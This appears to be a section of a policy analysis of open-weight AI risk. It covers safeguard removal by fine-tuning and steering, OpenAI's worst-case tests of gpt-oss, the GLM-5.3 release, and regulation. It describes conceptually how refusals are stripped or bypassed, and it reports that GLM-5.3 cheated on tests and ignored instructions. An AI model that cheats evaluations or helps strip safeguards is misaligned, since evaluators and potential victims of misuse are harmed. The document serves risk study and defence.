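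Kumar and colleagues wanted models without safety training for their experiment, and they could download three whose refusals other people had already removed. These models gave harmful replies to between 73% and 94% of the requests before the curriculum restored their refusals. Nothing in the results suggests that the same people couldn't remove the refusals again.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses that kind of removal. Refusals often depend on a few thousand of a model's neurons, which someone with the weights can disable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switch off those neurons during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse with the rest of the network. This gives safety a kind of depth other than position in the text, which Qi and colleagues had noted might be possible. In tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, disabling three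 times as many neurons as before the training had little effect, and some attacks became up to 90% less successful. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact.

This makes it harder to strip a model of its refusals by the quickest methods. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly leave out attackers who retrain the model on harmful data. Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. That seems right for open weights, and it gives developers a reason to consider keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data as well.

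## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on its refusals to last, so it needs to know how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then tested the result.

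Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on OpenAI's test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are public, it can't add protections or revoke access.

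### The design

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. They acted as this attacker using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss in two ways. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. The second tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser to help. For cybersecurity, it practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's safety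 policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. The researchers left that out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that modest retraining was unlikely to change this.

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To find out whether the retrained model would also be more capable than models people could already use, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

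### What the test found

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was about as capable as the best open models or somewhat more so, and in most tests it was less capable than o3:

| Biology test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure laboratory knowledge | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About equal |
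| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The expert scores on the two tests are calculated differently. On the multiple-choice test, the 80% score comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model tested beat that. On the test of unpublished procedures, the 36.4% score is the 80th percentile among 12 specialists.

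SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network intrusions unaided. Removing refusals made no difference because the original had never refused these tasks. Many failures came from general faults such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system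 would risk being noticed.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them, and wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it. In the abstract of the ICLR conference version, they no longer mention that decision and write that they believe the net new harm "is limited".

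The comparison with other open models was uneven. The researchers retrained gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but mostly tested the others as published, using prompts to get past their refusals. This probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. But the test didn't show how dangerous the other models could become with similar retraining. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking also came out during the work and raised the baseline. If OpenAI had finished before then, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

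The results also cast doubt on filtering training data as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological text from the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with studies in which filtering greatly reduced such knowledge, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They suggest that success depends on the details of the filtering, and that removing whole scientific fields works better than removing niche topics.

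### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. One urgent recommendation it declined was to let the model make several attempts at every test and choose the best. OpenAI had already tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.

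METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other. The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

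METR's main criticism is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share or explain them. This matters because o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the claim that these models were below High depended heavily on the fourth, which tests the ability to find errors in published laboratory procedures. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop that test from its criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added the test on unpublished procedures, where every model also fell short of the experts. This strengthens the finding, but outsiders still can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

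Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the retraining in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* and called this kind of test mandatory for open models. He also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High but thought its release was beneficial on balance.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Such tests become more important as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

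### Whether the test also covers steering

Someone with the weights of gpt-oss can steer it instead of retraining it. Steering needs no training run if suitable models already exist, but it only reweights what those models predict, whereas fine-tuning can add knowledge and skill. A worst-case fine-tuning test therefore probably also covers the risk from steering.

In theory, the best possible fine-tuned model should be at least as dangerous as the best steered one, provided it is large enough to learn everything the original model and the steering method can do together. Reward-guided steering and reinforcement learning with the same reward and a KL penalty have the same ideal result. Even when a token-by-token method misses that ideal, an attacker could train a copy of the model on the steered text until it wrote in much the same way.

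Most of the experiments in earlier sections fit this argument. A large Llama model did much worse in mathematics when proxy-tuned than when tuned directly. When Lu and colleagues steered a model past a trained refusal to do mathematics, it did about as well as the same model without the refusal, so steering recovered the model's ability but added little.

The gpt-oss results support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Steering can also weaken refusals, and anyone running the model can connect it to a browser. A steered gpt-oss might therefore perform nearly as well in biology as the retrained one at a much lower cost, but there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

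The argument has gaps, though. It concerns the best possible fine-tuning, while OpenAI tested particular training runs. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try combining gpt-oss with other language models, which can be done by adding another model's logits. They did try two methods that resemble the search methods described earlier, but neither uses a second model's predictions. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help in biology. In cybersecurity, letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps raised scores by at most four percentage points. Steering has also beaten direct tuning in at least one test, in which Liu, Han and colleagues measured how truthfully models answered misleading questions.

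A second model can also contribute knowledge that gpt-oss lacks. OpenAI has published the vocabulary of gpt-oss, so another developer could later release a specialised model that uses the same tokens, which OpenAI could not have tested in August 2025. An attacker who had such a model could usually ask it directly, which makes this gap less important. It is harder to dismiss the risk that an attacker retrains gpt-oss and then steers the retrained version. OpenAI tested only retraining, and the true worst case might combine the two methods.

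The test also doesn't measure how many people could reach the worst case. Few attackers have a million dollars for computing, while steering can cost little more than running the models. But only one person needs to retrain the model, because others can download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Steering needs a special decoder and often extra models running at every step, so most people would find a downloaded retrained model easier to use.

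Whether a fine-tuning test is enough depends on what the developer wants to prove. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous even without refusals. Steering weakens that argument only if it makes the model more capable than retraining did. If a developer argues instead that attackers can't remove a model's safeguards, a fine-tuning test is much weaker evidence about steering. Casper and colleagues warn that protection against one kind of tampering can fail against another, and they want worst-case tests to include steering. OpenAI could have added this with fairly little extra work by running steered versions of both the original and the retrained model through its existing tests.

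### Withholding the base model

Emulated disalignment needs both a base model and its aligned version. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in its final, safety-trained form, so it did not give attackers both models.

Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, an altered version of the smaller model that continues text much as a base model would. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris claims to have recovered the base model's probabilities "with some error", but not its original weights. The altered model still sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant.

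Steering uses a model's probabilities, so an attacker doesn't need the original base weights and could use an approximate base model instead. The approximation may work less well than the real one, because strong steering would magnify its errors. But someone who can retrain gpt-oss to resemble a base model can also retrain it to stop refusing, and then wouldn't need to steer it with a second model. OpenAI removed the refusals this way in its own test, with little loss of ability.

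Withholding the base model also hinders legitimate work. Auditors need it to use *Diff Mining*, one of the decoding defences in the previous section requires it, and researchers who study how alignment changes a model need both versions. For gpt-oss-20b, withholding the base model seems to have delayed outsiders briefly. This might delay them longer for a much larger model that costs more to retrain, but withholding it is a poor substitute for checking what the model can do without its safeguards.

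### Marginal risk and small steps

By comparing gpt-oss with other open models, OpenAI estimated its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If an attacker can already get the same help from DeepSeek R1, keeping gpt-oss private does little to stop them.

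How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) suggests also comparing it with offering the same model only through an API, and warns that the API's safeguards can fail. OpenAI partly allowed for this in biology by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. A real attacker might get less, and OpenAI could block their account. A model no better than o3 could therefore still add some risk when anyone can download it.

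Small improvements can also add up to a large one. Suppose a score of 50 on some test marks a severe danger, and the best open model scores 20. Every developer follows a rule that a new open model may score at most 5 points above the current best. After six releases, the best open model could score 50 even though every developer followed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach High without any single large improvement.

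*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. The sixth release adds 5 points compared with the previous model, but at least 30 compared with the technology people had before modern AI. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state it clearly.

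The problem extends beyond open models. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all take competitors' models into account. If one company weakens its protections, the others may follow. GovAI argues that matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, the risk from bad health advice grows with the number of users, even if another model gives equally bad advice.

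The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* raises a moral objection, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk, and that developers should coordinate to avoid building dangerous models at all. This is a strong argument for common rules but weaker as advice to a single company, because one company's restraint doesn't withdraw the models that others have published. Mowshowitz accepts that matching existing models adds little danger, but worries that companies can repeatedly release a model because it is better than its rivals, though not by enough to count as a significant advance.

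OpenAI guarded against this by also requiring gpt-oss to stay below High, whatever other companies had released. In the example, a fixed limit of 40 would have stopped the series after the fourth release. But such a limit works only if the company doesn't raise it, and outsiders can't check that while the thresholds are secret. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on a changing standard and on internal rules without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

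*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) accepts that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm a model will cause later, but still uses relative capability to decide how much testing a model needs. It recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only lighter checks for those well below them. But because the best closed models keep improving, an open model that needed the strictest checks one year could qualify for the lightest a few years later, even though it would be just as dangerous.

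## Two open releases of 2026, Inkling and GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026, two companies released open-weight models and explained publicly how they had weighed the risks. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines argued that Inkling added little to the risk from models people could already download. Z.ai could not make that argument, because GLM-5.3 was better at breaking into computer systems than any earlier open model.

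### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) divides the decision to release a model into two questions: how much harm the model could do and how well the world is prepared for it.

To answer the first, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become. The internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages, made through text, images and audio. The company paired these harmful requests with similar but harmless ones to check whether the model seemed safe only because it refused everything. Outside the company, Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons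 and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

On the internal tests, both models scored in line with other open models. Thinking Machines concluded from all its evidence that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, it supported this marginal-risk argument with a fine-tuning study, which was still rare among open-weight developers.

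Thinking Machines accepts that a model can add risk without being more capable than other models, so it also considered whether Inkling made existing abilities easier to use. For example, a model that can interpret photographs might help someone who can't describe a technical problem in words, even if it has no more technical knowledge than a text-only model.

The baseline for such comparisons soon rose, as Wallace and colleagues had warned it could. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks after Thinking Machines published its reasoning on 31 July 2026, so a developer who applies the same test now could pass with a far more dangerous model than Inkling.

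The second question, whether the world is ready, comes up less often in release decisions. Readiness here means that organisations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and that researchers have built tools to help them. But defenders need capable models to prepare, and wider access also gives those models to people who want to misuse them.

Thinking Machines proposes to manage this conflict by releasing models in stages. A developer might first offer a monitored API, give vetted defenders access, or host fine-tuning on its own computers, which lets customers adapt the weights without receiving a copy and lets the developer inspect their training data. The developer can reverse any of these steps if something goes wrong, but it can't take back published weights. The company says a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage, and move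 quickly enough that what defenders learn is still current.

This is a sensible approach, but, as with gpt-oss, it would be more convincing with thresholds that outsiders could check.

### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first gave it only to selected partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay before the weights became public, and that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control of the model after that. In a news report the same month, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

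In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. The company compared it with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and with closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in software, % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
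| ExploitBench: turning a known flaw into a working attack, % | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Finding flaws is often more useful to defenders, who can repair a flaw without building an attack. Attackers need to do both, and there GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's scores.

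Outside testers confirmed the improvement. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

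The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model sometimes got its results by cheating. Such cheating can inflate a benchmark score, and Z.ai had tried to prevent it in its own tests by limiting which websites the model could reach.

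### Anthropic's warning

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to trusted defenders because of its skill at building attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article for the web-hosting company Donweb, reports that in that comparison GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These rates, 12.2% and 13.7%, are close enough for the difference to be chance.

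Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals stay with the published weights, and skilled attackers can remove those too, by retraining or steering. Anthropic's figures therefore probably understate how vulnerable the model is.

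Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its main advantage in the comparison is the safeguards that only a closed provider can enforce. The programmer jyn points out this motive in *a year to fix security* but thinks Anthropic is right. The evidence for GLM-5.3's hacking ability doesn't depend on Anthropic, since CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all tested it separately. Capability tests can't show how much real harm will follow.

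Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, wrote on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its weights came out, according to Blanco. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often discover attacks late. Attribution is also especially hard for an open model, because no provider has a record of the requests when someone runs GLM-5.3 privately, as Anthropic does when someone attacks with Claude. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

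### The case for publishing weights

Some arguments for open weights don't depend on how the dispute over GLM-5.3 turns out. Thinking Machines calls safe open models public goods. Every model carries its makers' assumptions and biases, and with open weights other people can inspect and change them. The company also argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the model directly.

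Open models are also often much cheaper than closed ones and can run on a company's own hardware, according to *Wired*'s article, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A bank could use one to search its software for flaws without sending the code to another company. Z.ai released a scanning service for this kind of work, OpenVuln, alongside GLM-5.3.

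Another argument for open models is that they limit the concentration of power. Thinking Machines warns that without strong ones, the skills needed to train and run AI may stay within a few labs. Customers who depend on a lab to run a model can also lose access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A business running GLM-5.3 on its own machines could not have been cut off this way.

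Some supporters go further and argue that openness makes AI safer. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an accidental attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as an example of open models making cyber defence easier. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back their open competitors. Those companies do have an interest in doing so, but companies that publish weights have interests too. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, and Z.ai gains users and attention from its releases.

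### The case for caution

Supporters of restrictions stress that a provider can't filter, monitor or recall a model once its weights are public. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 listed 410,074 downloads in a single month, and by then other people had published 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The download count doesn't show how many people use the model, but Z.ai couldn't realistically recall so many copies.

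Losing the provider's monitoring may matter more than losing the model's refusals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used the best closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the provider, and that this risk helped deter many of them. In his view, GLM-5.2 had removed that risk before the more capable GLM-5.3 came out.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) shows how much a provider can see of its model's misuse. It describes groups that Anthropic caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and estimates how much the model added to the speed, scale and depth of their work. The cases also show that criminals use closed models despite the monitoring, but such misuse is much harder to detect on open models.

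GLM-5.3's hardware requirements give some protection against misuse for now. The model has 753 billion parameters, which need about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users will therefore rent machines or go through a hosting company, and a host can monitor requests. Compression and smaller models weaken this protection. In late September, jyn wrote that the recently released GLM-5.3-flash had already made dangerous hacking ability cheap.

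Both sides agree that defenders should use the new models to find and repair flaws. jyn thinks installing the repairs is the hard part. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can start at once, while a hospital may take months to update its machines, so equal access to a model doesn't give attackers and defenders an equal chance.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, or train the finished model to resist later changes.

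O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the first section's figures on filtered models that resisted retraining. Before training the models, they removed text that could help someone create biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to decide which to remove. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Safeguards added after training were more than ten times easier to undo than the filtering.

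Filtering also limits decoding-time steering, because steering can only reweight what the models involved have learned. Suppose the next word in a set of instructions is one of four candidates and only one is correct. A model that has learned the answer might give the correct word a probability of 0.7 before safety training and 0.1 afterwards, while each wrong word rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The correct word's odds against any one wrong word fall from 7:1 to 1:3, and reversing the difference between the two versions restores the original odds. A model that never learned the answer gives all four words 0.25 both before and after safety training. The difference is then zero, so no steering weight can make the correct word more likely than the others.

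O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A second language model or a reward model with the relevant knowledge could also steer a filtered model towards correct answers. In both cases, the attacker has to get the knowledge from outside the filtered model.

It is much less clear that filtering can work for hacking. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing one, so removing everything useful to a hacker would probably ruin the model for programmers. Thinking Machines is researching how to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, especially those that depend on specialised knowledge. It hopes to reduce them by selecting the training data or changing the model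 afterwards, and describes this as an open research question. Biology is a better candidate for that approach than cybersecurity, though OpenAI's disappointing results from filtering for gpt-oss show that it can fail in biology too.

The other approach is to train against tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training. Their method repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It also trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities. The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning that quickly broke earlier safeguards.

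Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random seed, could defeat a safeguard that had seemed durable. Developers can simulate only some of the attacks people will try, and an attacker who fails can change the settings and try again.

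Tamper-resistant training doesn't necessarily limit steering, because steering doesn't change the model's weights. If the training makes refusals hard to remove but leaves the knowledge in place, a decoder can still raise the probability of the suppressed answer. Training that removes the knowledge limits steering in the same way filtering does.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules for open-weight developers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and gave the European Commission power to enforce those rules from August 2026. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

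The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the code, safeguards should be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Its examples include filtering training data and withholding the weights at first, which closely match the measures discussed above.

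The code requires signatories to protect their model weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that each more capable open release could exempt more models at other companies.

People who modify an open model can also become responsible for it under the EU's rules. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that, and steering involves no further training of the model. The duties on model developers are therefore unlikely to apply to someone who uses a steered model to commit a crime, though other laws still do.

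The US federal government has generally encouraged open models. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports them as a source of innovation and a way to spread American technology. It also assigns CAISI to evaluate advanced models, including Chinese ones, which is why CAISI tested GLM-5.3. CAISI can warn defenders about what it finds, but its evaluations don't stop anyone from downloading the model.

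Export controls are the main proposal for going further. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government moved to withdraw it that May. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also concerned closed models. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a government can restrict an American company's weights or the chips that a foreign company needs for training. It has little chance of stopping the spread of weights that people in many countries have already copied.

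### How far behind open models are

Restrictions on a closed model's API prevent misuse only until an open model can do the same things. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

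CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Anthropic's comparison implies a similar delay for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in its October 2026 article *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one in general ability.

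The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. The gap also varies widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 had no gap in finding flaws but a clear one in exploiting them. Companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing models than behind the best ones on sale.

For an attacker, the gap may be smaller than any of these figures. When CAISI compared the Chinese open model Kimi K3 with closed American models, it switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. If the safeguards work, an attacker may already get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

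Withholding log-probabilities from a new closed model can therefore keep people from steering that model, but open-weight models will probably have comparable abilities within about half a year. The delay still helps if defenders use it. During the months when only Mythos Preview could build attacks so well, Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. When GLM-5.3 came out, attackers could not use the vulnerabilities that the software's owners had already repaired.
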